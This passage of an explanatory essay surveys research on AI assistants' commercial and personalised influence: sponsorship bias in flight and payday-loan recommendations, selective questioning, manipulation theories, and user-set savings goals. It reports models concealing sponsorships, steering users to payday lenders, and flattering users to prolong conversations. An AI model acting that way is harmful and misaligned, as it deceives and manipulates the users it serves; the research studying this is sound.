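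The models rarely made false claims to promote sponsors, but they often failed to disclose the sponsorship. When customers asked to book with an unsponsored airline, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored rival, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. On average, the models left out the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the rival. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, left it out about 98% of the time.

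### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments with ten open models and two of OpenAI's, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Only the OpenAI models were among the original 23. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and the alternative between $500 and $700. The main findings held up. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 of their trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

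The replication also confirmed that customers' wealth strongly affects recommendations. With a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers who had $500 and to 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

Both teams used LLMs to classify many of the replies, and the exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Maier and colleagues had three different LLMs judge the same 1,000 replies, the share recommending the sponsored flight came out at 47%, 65% or 71%, and the share hiding a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. Their first attempt at the flight experiment gave a rate of only 4.7% because the judge reached its word limit before giving a verdict. The pattern across experiments is more reliable than any single figure, and the estimates of concealment are the least reliable.

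Maier and colleagues then added a short request, never longer than about thirty tokens, to the customer's message and counted how often the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added to the customer's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
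| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The effect of the table request was similar whichever LLM did the judging, and larger than the effect of changing the provider's instructions. Telling GPT-4o in those instructions to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced it to zero. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even after an instruction to act only for the customer.

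The table probably helped less than it appears to, because the request for it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. The clear criterion seems to have helped most. A customer who says what counts as a good choice leaves the model little room to favour anyone. Asking only for independent advice leaves the meaning of "independent" up to the model. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, recommended the sponsored flight as often after such a request as before it.

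### Why the remedy may not last

These requests overrode an instruction that was only a suggestion. A provider could make the instruction firm, and a model that follows a chain of command like OpenAI's would then put it above the customer's request. Gpt-oss-120b, an open model that follows instructions closely, still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials when the customer asked it to disregard the sponsorship. A model trained on advertisers' bids, as in Alibaba's LLM-Auction, might need no sponsorship instruction at all, but Maier and colleagues did not test such a model.

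A table can also only compare the options the assistant has. In the experiment, the model always received both flights. On a real booking site, software decides which flights the model receives. If it leaves out a cheaper flight, the table will look just as neutral and the customer will have no reason to object.

An assistant can also steer users towards a sponsor's product through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, imagines two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. One is much more comfortable, and the other is much better in some other way. An assistant that favours the comfortable pair asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the comfortable pair, even if they care most about the feature the assistant never mentioned.

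Li tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed in advance. One LLM asked the shopper a question, and another recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength but not its rival's, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. Compared with a neutral question, this left the shopper with a worse product in 12 of 40 cases and a better one in none. A milder instruction, which mentioned the commercial interest but told the questioner to remain helpful, had no effect.

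An LLM judge checked 20 of the one-sided conversations and correctly found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, since the recommender had followed the shopper's answer. Both outsiders and users would have to examine the question to find the steering. Li found that one further neutral question removed almost all of the harm, which suggests a remedy at least as simple as asking for a table, though the shopper would first have to realise that something was missing.

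Relying on users has a general weakness, because someone who notices nothing has no reason to type a special request. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to a persuasive bookshop assistant noticed any steering. Maier and colleagues favour teaching people to make such requests routinely, which would cost far less than retraining every commercial assistant. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much extra a sponsor can charge, as these services did for air fares. But a comparison service that earns commissions from sellers would have the same conflict of interest.

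Neither remedy helps the person considering a payday loan much. Maier and colleagues point out that someone in financial distress cannot shop around. They tested their requests only on flights, and the best one relied on a price rule, which doesn't help when the right advice is not to borrow from any of the lenders.

### When the assistant does the shopping

Assistants increasingly compare and buy products on a user's behalf, which changes how a sponsor can influence a purchase. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look through more listings than people do and are less likely to pass over a listing because it is ranked low. The attributes shown in a listing may therefore matter more than its place on the page. A seller trying to reach agents would get less from buying the top position and more from improving, or embellishing, its product description.

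Whom the agent works for also matters. In another paper from September 2026, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, Wadi and Ma varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to, as Li describes, and attribute sponsorship bias to the assigned role. This fits the flight experiments, where most models favoured the sponsor more when told to serve the company and less when told to serve the customer. Users normally cannot see this assignment because it is part of the provider's instructions.

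### Which harms researchers have measured

In the e-book experiment, a persuasive assistant changed what real people chose. Most of them did not notice, and some reversed their decision to keep the book once they knew. The experiment did not find that they ended up with books they valued less. No participants lost money, and Salvi and colleagues observed only one shopping session.

The flight and loan experiments measured what models recommend. A traveller who accepted the sponsored flight in the replication would have paid between $500 and $1,000 too much, but no one has measured how many travellers would accept. The 61.2% from the bookshop is not a suitable estimate, because giving in there cost nothing, while a traveller who sees both fares has an obvious reason to refuse. Most of the newer models did state the price. Li's shoppers were measurably worse off, but Li had invented their preferences.

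Larger harms can only be inferred from these results. Sponsored advice could plausibly lead some people into debt or towards poor medical products, since most of the models would recommend payday lenders and people rarely notice persuasion. The bookshop promoted its books at random, so the effect would plausibly be stronger if sponsors used a user model to pick receptive people. With repeated use, people might come to trust an assistant that has served them well and accept its sponsored suggestions more readily, or they might learn to recognise the sales talk and ignore it.

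## When does personalised influence become manipulation?

The persuasive bookshop assistants rarely invented facts, and fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to them noticed any steering. Readers will disagree about whether that is manipulation or selling. The distinction matters because legislators have begun to write the word "manipulative" into law, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation.

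The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, begins with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by argument. It lists ten other things he might try that could each reasonably count as manipulation, such as charming her, making her feel guilty, nagging her or exaggerating the advantages of what he wants. They all differ from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. Finding what they have in common is harder, because exaggeration works only if Tonya doesn't notice it, while nagging is impossible to miss.

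### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. The weaknesses may be biases that almost everyone shares, such as following the crowd, or personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

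On this definition, a true message can be manipulative. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they were likely to feel worst. They see little wrong with listing a doctor's contact details on a health website.

But some manipulation seems to happen in plain view. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Susser and colleagues answer a similar objection about open guilt trips by saying they suspect the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it doesn't fit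 Zaire's advertisers, whose methods are common knowledge in her profession.

Klenk also objects that if influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, then whether a salesperson manipulates depends on how alert the customer is. In the bookshop, the same instructions would have counted as manipulation of the customers who noticed nothing, but only as attempted manipulation of the rest. Klenk worries that governments using this definition will try to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining the companies.

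### Bypassing reason

Another approach is to define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people think. Taken literally, though, this definition covers very little. None of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning altogether, and the bookshop's customers read the descriptions and compared the books.

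A definition of manipulation that includes every non-rational influence is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which do not seem obviously manipulative even when they teach smokers nothing new. Dressing up for a job interview is another example, because one smart outfit tells an employer almost nothing about how the candidate will usually look or behave.

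Several philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators rely on their targets' ability to reason and turn it against them. Robert Noggle points out that people's attention can go wrong as well as their beliefs, when they concentrate on what matters less. This account fits the bookshop assistants' flat descriptions of rival books. It is a worse fit for a teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in. Nagging is a standard example of manipulation, yet the parent may see the situation clearly throughout.

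### Carelessness about reasons

Under Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something and choose their method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Even if a salesperson knows that a car suits the buyer, the pitch is manipulative if the salesperson would have used it whether or not it showed the buyer why the car was suitable.

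Klenk applies this to the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders are not manipulative if the app's designers chose them because they give users a reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to increase use of the app even if they gave no such reason.

This definition explains what is wrong in Zaire's case, and it does not depend on how alert the target is. But it would also make a great deal of ordinary life manipulative, including much commercial selling, many of the ways parents get small children to do things, and probably the candidate's smart outfit. Klenk accepts this breadth and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it means that a provider cannot tell whether to stop a practice just by learning that it is manipulative.

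### Control over another's choices

In *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, Douglas and De Marco (2024) ask when influence in the grey area between subliminal advertising and accurate, balanced information becomes concerning. They examine advertising that uses AI to target small groups.

The idea that control is what matters goes back further in medical ethics. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who would be upset if a patient refused a drug, and who makes that clear. The patient is not convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Nobody has hidden anything, and the patient could refuse, though only with difficulty.

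The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulators leave their targets able to choose, and usually count on them to do so. The degree of control also cannot fully explain what makes influence manipulative, because a good argument can settle a decision without manipulating anyone. A scan that shows a tumour, for example, may settle a patient's decision more reliably than any guilt trip could.

A provider can also control how a group behaves without controlling any individual in it. The bookshop's instruction to persuade made sponsored books far more popular, although any customer could easily have refused them. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that the objection about manipulation is stronger against the whole system of influence than against single interactions.

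### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Manipulation sometimes leaves people better off, so bad results can't be the only thing wrong with it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which is damage to the person's ability to decide independently. Manipulation causes process harm whatever the outcome.

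Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and inadvertently trigger an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm without a process harm. Susser and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a well-meaning manipulator secretly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man becomes healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he behaves as he does.

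El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, meaning damage to the process of deciding, because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The researchers list six mechanisms of AI persuasion and rank them by how likely each is to cause process harm.

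| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, guilt, gaslighting, threats, pressure to conform | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", simulated feelings, a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mimicry, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
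| Changes to the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, framing, cherry-picked information | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to preferences, personality or mood | Lower |

Personalisation ranks last because a good argument can be personal. An assistant recommending a train might mention its speed to someone in a hurry and its smaller carbon footprint to someone worried about the climate. Personalisation is more dangerous when combined with other mechanisms, such as when a system uses fear on someone it knows to be anxious. El-Sayed and colleagues present the ranking as a rough guide to which problems developers should tackle first. A mechanism ranked in the middle can still have a strong effect, as cherry-picking seems to have had in the bookshop.

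### Four cases

The choice of definition matters more for some kinds of influence than for others. Suppose an assistant does one of the following:

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Bypassing or damaging reason | Carelessness about reasons | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable tyre, truthfully, because its maker paid | Only if the payment is secret and trust counts as a weakness | Mostly no | Yes, if payment alone decided | Slight |
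| Offers a sleep remedy when the user is exhausted | Yes, if it secretly picked the moment for weak resistance | Partly | Yes, if it picked the moment because tired people buy | Moderate |
| Frightens a smoker who asked for it, using real dangers | No | No, unless all appeals to emotion count | No | Possibly strong, but requested |
| Flatters a lonely user to keep them talking | Usually | Yes, if the praise is unfounded | Yes | Grows with dependence |

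The accounts differ most on the paid recommendation. The customer receives good reasons and can weigh them, so nothing has bypassed their judgement. But if the provider conceals the payment, the customer will probably believe that the assistant chose the tyre on merit, and so will check it less carefully. For Klenk, what matters is how the provider selected the tyre. If it held an auction decided by bids alone, it disregarded the customer's reasons entirely. If it excluded every unsuitable tyre and then let money decide among the rest, it showed some regard for those reasons, and the verdict is less clear.

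The sleep remedy is a difficult case because exhaustion makes the remedy relevant but also makes the user worse at judging whether to buy it. If the user asks for help at three in the morning, the assistant has not chosen the moment. It could still answer the question and suggest waiting until the next day to buy anything, as one would expect from an adviser who wanted the user to see the reasons clearly. A system that holds back the offer until the user is tired is much closer to the psychiatrist's advertisement.

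The appeal to fear is the easiest of the four to defend, even though it is the most emotional. The smoker knows what is happening, and fear is a fitting response to lung cancer. If the assistant invented a symptom, the appeal would count as manipulation on almost every account. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or fabricating dangers, which excludes accurate warnings. The user's request also helps to justify the appeal, although how far users can authorise influence on themselves is a separate question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving manipulates Tonya to stop her returning to an abusive partner whom she has firmly decided to leave. Many people would think he was right and still wish he had found another way.

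Flattery that a system selects because it prolongs the conversation looks bad on nearly every account of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that appeals from human-like systems work especially well on people seeking social connection. They also hold that AI systems have no feelings, so warm words always risk creating a false belief that somebody cares. The best defence of flattery is that a lonely person has a good reason to talk to something pleasant, but this justifies only honest company, which a system can provide without praising a bad poem.

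### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A provider needs a test that is easier to apply than a philosophical definition. One possible sign of manipulation is that the influence would stop working if the user knew who was behind it and how it worked. A customer who learns that Bolt paid for the recommendation may still want the tyre, because the reasons for buying it have not changed. The compliments would probably lose most of their appeal if the lonely user learned that the system chose them to lengthen the session.

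If influence stops working once it is disclosed, it probably depended partly on concealment, but we can conclude much less if it keeps working. Zaire understood the baby advertisements, and they still affected her. In the bookshop, labels and a warning had no clear effect on what people chose. Susser and colleagues explain that a notice may achieve little because people can neutralise manipulation only if they understand who is manipulating them, by what strategy and why.

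### Would the user endorse it later?

Relying on users' later approval seems to respect them more than making a judgement on their behalf. A former smoker, for example, may well be grateful for the frightening messages that urged them to quit. This approach also fits Susser and colleagues' view that people act autonomously when they could reflect on their motives and endorse them as their own.

A user's approval is weak evidence, however, if the influence also shaped that approval. Burtell and Woodside mention a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who told a magazine that she was "happily retired from human relationships." She may have thought hard about what she wanted, but she might have said the same if the chatbot had gradually made other people seem less worthwhile. Her happiness doesn't show which happened.

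Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people who receive good advice later approve of it, and that 90% of people who are skilfully manipulated also approve. An observer who initially thinks good advice and manipulation are equally likely, and then learns that the user approves, should raise the probability of good advice only from 50% to about 51%. If only 30% of manipulated people approved, the probability would rise to 76%. Regret is more informative than approval even in the first case, where it makes manipulation twice as likely as good advice.

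Assistants that learn from approval could make this worse. Burtell and Woodside describe a concern that recommendation systems have an incentive to change people's preferences to make those preferences easier to predict. Researchers at UC Berkeley found in simulations that such a system could change how preferences would otherwise have developed, though in 2023 it was unclear whether this happened in practice.

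Education also changes the views by which people later judge it, so a provider cannot ignore every opinion it has influenced. It could ask users what they want before the influence begins, then ask again after a period without the assistant, once they know what the assistant was doing. It could also compare their answers with those of similar users whom it did not try to influence. Even users who sincerely approve may approve only of the outcome. Susser and colleagues imagine a man whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, leaving him glad to be rid of it but confused and suspicious about what changed him.

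### Does it use a vulnerability?

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied ever targeting advertisements this way. Susser and colleagues cite the report and add that a bank could use similar methods to advertise expensive loans to people desperate for money.

Influence can exploit a person's vulnerability even when it is disclosed, so a test based on disclosure alone would miss some problems. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a worker tries to win a promotion by tempting a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. The worker doesn't hide the plan, but it still works because of the rival's addiction.

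But an assistant often has to take account of a user's weakness to help them. El-Sayed and colleagues regard it as rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. An assistant could use the stored note about a user's fear of failure to reassure them or to sell them a course. It is more useful to ask whether the system chose the message because the user's judgement was weak than whether it used a vulnerability at all, which would rule out both uses. In the case of the sleep remedy, the question is whether the system would have picked the same moment if tired people were no more likely to buy.

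This is probably the best of the three markers for judging personalised influence, because the user model reveals individual weaknesses. It is also the hardest for users to apply, since they rarely know why a system chose a message.

### Can anyone manipulate without meaning to?

Susser and colleagues make intention part of their definition of manipulation, which makes it hard to apply to software. Suppose a company's algorithm tries different messages and keeps the ones that increase sales. It may settle on messages that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody chose them and the algorithm may have no intentions.

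Even among people, manipulation may not require a clear intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for someone to aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

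Klenk goes further in a separate chapter on social media, arguing that the algorithms that choose newsfeed posts manipulate people because they do not intend to reveal users' reasons. This argument may be too broad, because if no software can have that intention, even an assistant's clear and balanced explanation of a mortgage would be manipulative. It seems better to ask what purpose the provider had in selecting the system's behaviour.

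Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids the difficulty by starting with the person affected. It holds that people are manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour in the relevant way, and that technology can make such injustice possible whether or not it has intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues also leave intention out of their definition of manipulative AI outputs, which refers to the outputs' likely effect on a person's decision-making. Their definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden either, although Susser co-wrote the paper.

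OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows why the provider's knowledge matters. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit people, the model's flattery was an accident, not manipulation. On Baron's view, whether it was manipulation depends on how careful OpenAI was about what training on users' ratings might reward. Once a provider has seen the flattery, calling it an accident is a much weaker excuse. A company that kept the same training target because flattered users stayed longer would be choosing the flattery, even if no employee wrote an instruction to flatter.

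Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties each contribute something innocent. An ad auction, for example, can end up giving the most suggestible customers the most one-sided advice without anyone intending it. Only the provider can see the whole process, and it could check whether the system puts the most sales pressure on the people least likely to resist.

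## Can users set the goals themselves?

The smoker who asks for frightening messages has chosen both the goal and one method of pursuing it. Setting a goal can turn that single request into a standing instruction. People can already type a goal into an assistant's custom instructions, but these don't show them what the assistant then tried or when its permission ends.

### A plan to save £150 a month

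Suppose a user called Marta wants to save £150 a month towards a deposit on a flat but knows that she usually spends the money. A workable arrangement would have five parts.

1. Marta names an aim that she can check: £150 more in savings at the end of each month, with no new borrowing. Without the second condition, the assistant could succeed by getting her to save £150 and put the same amount on a credit card.
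2. She permits some methods and forbids others. The assistant may remind her, repeat her own reasons and suggest cheaper plans. It may not shame her, invent deadlines or use its stored note that she fears failure.
3. She sets a period of six months, with a review every two months. The permission lapses at the end unless she renews it.
4. The assistant records each attempt, including the method, the facts it took from the user model and what Marta did next.
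5. She can end the persuasion with one instruction, which the assistant obeys without arguing.

On the evening before the third month's transfer, friends invite Marta to a £90 concert. She asks the assistant to let her skip the transfer this month.

Cancelling the transfer at once would make the arrangement useless on the kind of evening she made it for, while refusing would put the assistant in charge of her money. Under her plan, the assistant tries once to change her mind. It repeats the reason she gave in the first month and points out that skipping would leave her with £750 after six months instead of £900. It also suggests transferring £60 now and the other £90 next month. If she still says no, it cancels the transfer and records the exchange. The goal stays at £150 until the next review, when she can use the record to reconsider it.

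The record may show that she asks to be let off only on Fridays, or that one kind of reminder has never worked. It would also show her whether the assistant had started recommending a savings account that pays the provider a commission.

### Why people depart from their own goals

Economists often explain evenings like this by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose the concert is worth 100 to Marta on the night and the saving is worth 130 later, but she counts anything that is not immediate at 70% of its value. A month ahead, neither is immediate, so she compares 70 with 91 and decides to save. On the evening itself, the concert counts in full, so she compares 100 with 91 and decides to go, even though the value of the concert and the flat hasn't changed.

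*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to online platforms. In its model, a forward-looking side of each user decides whether to visit a platform, while an impulsive side decides whether to stay. People may stay longer because the content is better or because they find it hard to stop, as with a bowl of crisps. A platform that measures only engagement can't tell which.

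Real feeds show the same gap. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

Assistants that learn about their users face this problem too. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes that models keep learning from explicit feedback, such as corrections, and implicit feedback, such as engagement. Gârbacea thinks the key challenge is telling stable preferences from passing noise. Marta's request on the concert evening is noise if she still wants the flat, but if she doesn't, it is important evidence that her goal has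 changed. Kirk and colleagues point out that asking people for their preferences can prompt them to reflect consciously, whereas inferring preferences from behaviour treats people as passive. Asking users to state a goal has that advantage, although the goal can go out of date.

### Training on clicks and training on the aim

Suppose the assistant has learned how Marta responds to each of the following messages. The figures are invented.

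| Message | Chance that she taps it | Chance that she saves that month | Expected savings after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0% | 70% | £630 |
| A quiz about her spending style | 40% | 50% | £450 |
| A reminder of the amount and her own reason | 10% | 80% | £720 |
| A warning that she is failing again | 30% | 85% | £765 |

A system trained on taps would send the quiz, which keeps Marta on her phone thinking about shopping and leaves her with £180 less than if the assistant had stayed silent. A system trained only on her savings would send the warning, which works best but uses the fear she put off limits. To choose the reminder, the system must first remove the forbidden methods and then pick whichever remaining message saves the most. Deducting points for shame would not be enough, because a large enough gain in savings would outweigh the deduction.

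Providers can also mix the two targets. Suppose the system scores each permitted message as the chance that Marta saves plus *w* times the chance that she taps. The quiz then scores 0.5 + 0.4*w* and the reminder 0.8 + 0.1*w*, so the system picks the quiz whenever *w* is above 1. Marta can see her goal on the screen but not the weight *w* that the provider gives to taps.

The row without a message shows that Marta would have saved in 70% of months anyway, so the reminder adds only 10 percentage points. A system that attributed every payment to its reminders would overestimate their effect and probably send too many. To measure what the reminders add, it would have to skip them in some months and compare the results.

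Flourish, a well-being app for students, combines both kinds of incentive. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), it rewards interactions with badges and streaks, but is also designed to encourage users to act in real life and connect with other people. The researchers evaluated it in a six-week randomised trial that measured emotional and social well-being. Well-being is a better measure of the app's success than use, since a student can keep up a long streak without feeling better.

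### Which Marta should the assistant serve?

Training a system on Marta's stated aim gives that aim priority over her wish to go to the concert, and she might reasonably ask why. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor", holding the user to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon", adapting to whatever they value now. It will miss real changes of mind if it always drops anchor and accept every excuse if it always chases the horizon.

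Lang imagines an adviser that models its user both as they are and as they would like to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. This becomes difficult when the user rejects the adviser's model of their ideals. For example, a host might offer meat to a lapsed vegetarian, who asks the adviser what to do and then denies that vegetarianism is one of her ideals. The adviser may have misread her from the beginning, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the ideal but deny it because she wants the meal. "I never believed that" suggests a misreading and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change of mind, but a person making excuses can say either.

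Ideals are also an unreliable guide on their own. Lang notes that people's ideas of who they want to be can be vague, romanticised or contradictory. For example, Marta may want both to own a flat by 35 and to be the friend who never misses a concert.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to rank such wishes, using people's desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. Marta wants to go to the concert, but she also wants to be someone who isn't swayed by such invitations, and on Frankfurt's view the second desire better reflects what she really wants. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about another desire is still only a desire, so it has no obvious authority over the first. Marta could equally wish that she felt less bound by her plans.

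Lang gives another reason for caution, drawn from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him instead. An adviser loyal to Huck's considered view would have urged him to betray Jim. Apparent weakness of will can be the start of a better view that the person can't yet defend.

Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser give each other reasons. The adviser might ask Marta whether earlier payments also felt too large, and what is different tonight. A sudden, major change in her aims needs a better explanation than a small one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser doesn't change its model of her. Marta has to explain why the adviser should believe that her aims have changed, but she doesn't have to show that the new aims are good, and the adviser can't veto what she does.

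This is more attractive than blind obedience or stubbornness, but it is demanding for everyone involved. Lang wants an adviser competent in every area of philosophy, and leaves for further work the design of advisers for people with little self-insight or capacity for long discussion. Someone buying a ticket won't want to be questioned at length. A provider that profits from long conversations would also have a respectable excuse for prolonging them.

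Lang argues that users cannot personalise the adviser's theory of when people have really changed their minds, because an adviser that accepted a new theory would undermine the authority by which it had accepted that theory. The developer therefore has to choose the theory, and the choice will affect every user who disagrees with their adviser about what they want.

Marta's plan avoids some of this by separating two decisions. The assistant follows her present wish about whether tonight's payment goes ahead, and her earlier commitment about what to keep reminding her of until the next review. It doesn't need to diagnose weakness of will to follow either rule. The drawback is that she can abandon the plan one evening at a time without ever deciding to.

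### Binding oneself in advance

Some people would want a stronger commitment, such as a self-binding contract that limits their later choices. Marta might ask the bank to lock her savings until they reach £900. Similarly, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey* has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Such contracts can work. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 clients an account that restricted access to their savings. Only 202 opened one, but after a year the average balance of all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than the control group's.

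Commitments can also go wrong. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a plan closer to Marta's, with regular instalments and a penalty that clients chose themselves. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and had to pay the penalty. People can therefore also be mistaken when they make a commitment, in this case about how they will behave later.

Locking money away differs from giving up the right to silence an assistant because, unlike a bank account, an assistant that Marta could not switch off might keep trying to persuade her in private. Lang compares such an arrangement to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought self-defeating, and holds that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to an assistant that disregards their own perspective. One could fairly reply that a narrow six-month promise is nothing like slavery,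 and that ignoring it would also disregard something Marta wanted. A sensible compromise would let her impose a day's delay on withdrawals, except in emergencies, but never on an instruction to stop persuading her.

### Does following an AI's advice help people?

This effort is worthwhile only if the persuasion does people some good, and the evidence for that is thin. Luettgau and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it.

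That result doesn't rule out a benefit from user-set goals. The participants had a single conversation and no plan they could return to, and Marta might save £900 without feeling any happier three weeks in. But the result is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how often people do what it suggests, because that measures its influence rather than its value to them.

Making the advice more personal has not clearly helped either. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk in which access to earlier chats had no effect on participants' social and emotional health. In their own five-day experiment on relationship advice, people who used the personalised chatbots ended up no more confident in their ability to cope than people who used the ordinary one. In a later task about unusual uses for a household object, people whose chatbot had a memory did accept slightly more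 of its plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones.

Frequent use may also have drawbacks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) studied people who relied mainly on ChatGPT and used it for at least 15 minutes a day, and found that they became less lonely and socialised more when they stopped using AI. The experiment concerned AI use in general, so it doesn't show that anyone received bad advice. But it suggests that a plan built on daily conversations with an AI should account for time taken away from other people, even when the user meets their savings goal on time.

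### Goals that shift through use

The assistant may also change the goals it is supposed to serve. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants found it more acceptable after five days to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Their view of sharing intimate information with an AI system shifted most. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the chatbots' effect from that of, say, spending a week thinking about the subject.

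The comparison between the groups is firmer evidence because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. People who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, though none of them had set out to rely less on their friends. Those whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on survey answers may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

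A larger dataset suggests something similar. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI was undermining people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing.

Lang describes how a personalised adviser could cause such a change. A user who thinks the adviser sees more than they do may accept a false description of themselves and then grow into it. If the assistant keeps telling Marta that she is a disciplined person who doesn't care much for concerts, she may eventually agree. Lang expects the danger to be greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly or have few others to talk to, and recommends that advisers restrain their influence by default. Lang also replies that advertisers, friends and family already nudge everyone,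 and that many separate personal assistants are less dangerous than one central system. The second reply is weaker if a few companies run most of those assistants and make them all behave the same way.

Marta's reviews could offer some protection. The assistant could keep her original wording and ask her to write down what she wants now before showing her any progress. It could also avoid proposing a higher target between reviews, since she never asked it to make her more ambitious.

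### Where the user's control should stop

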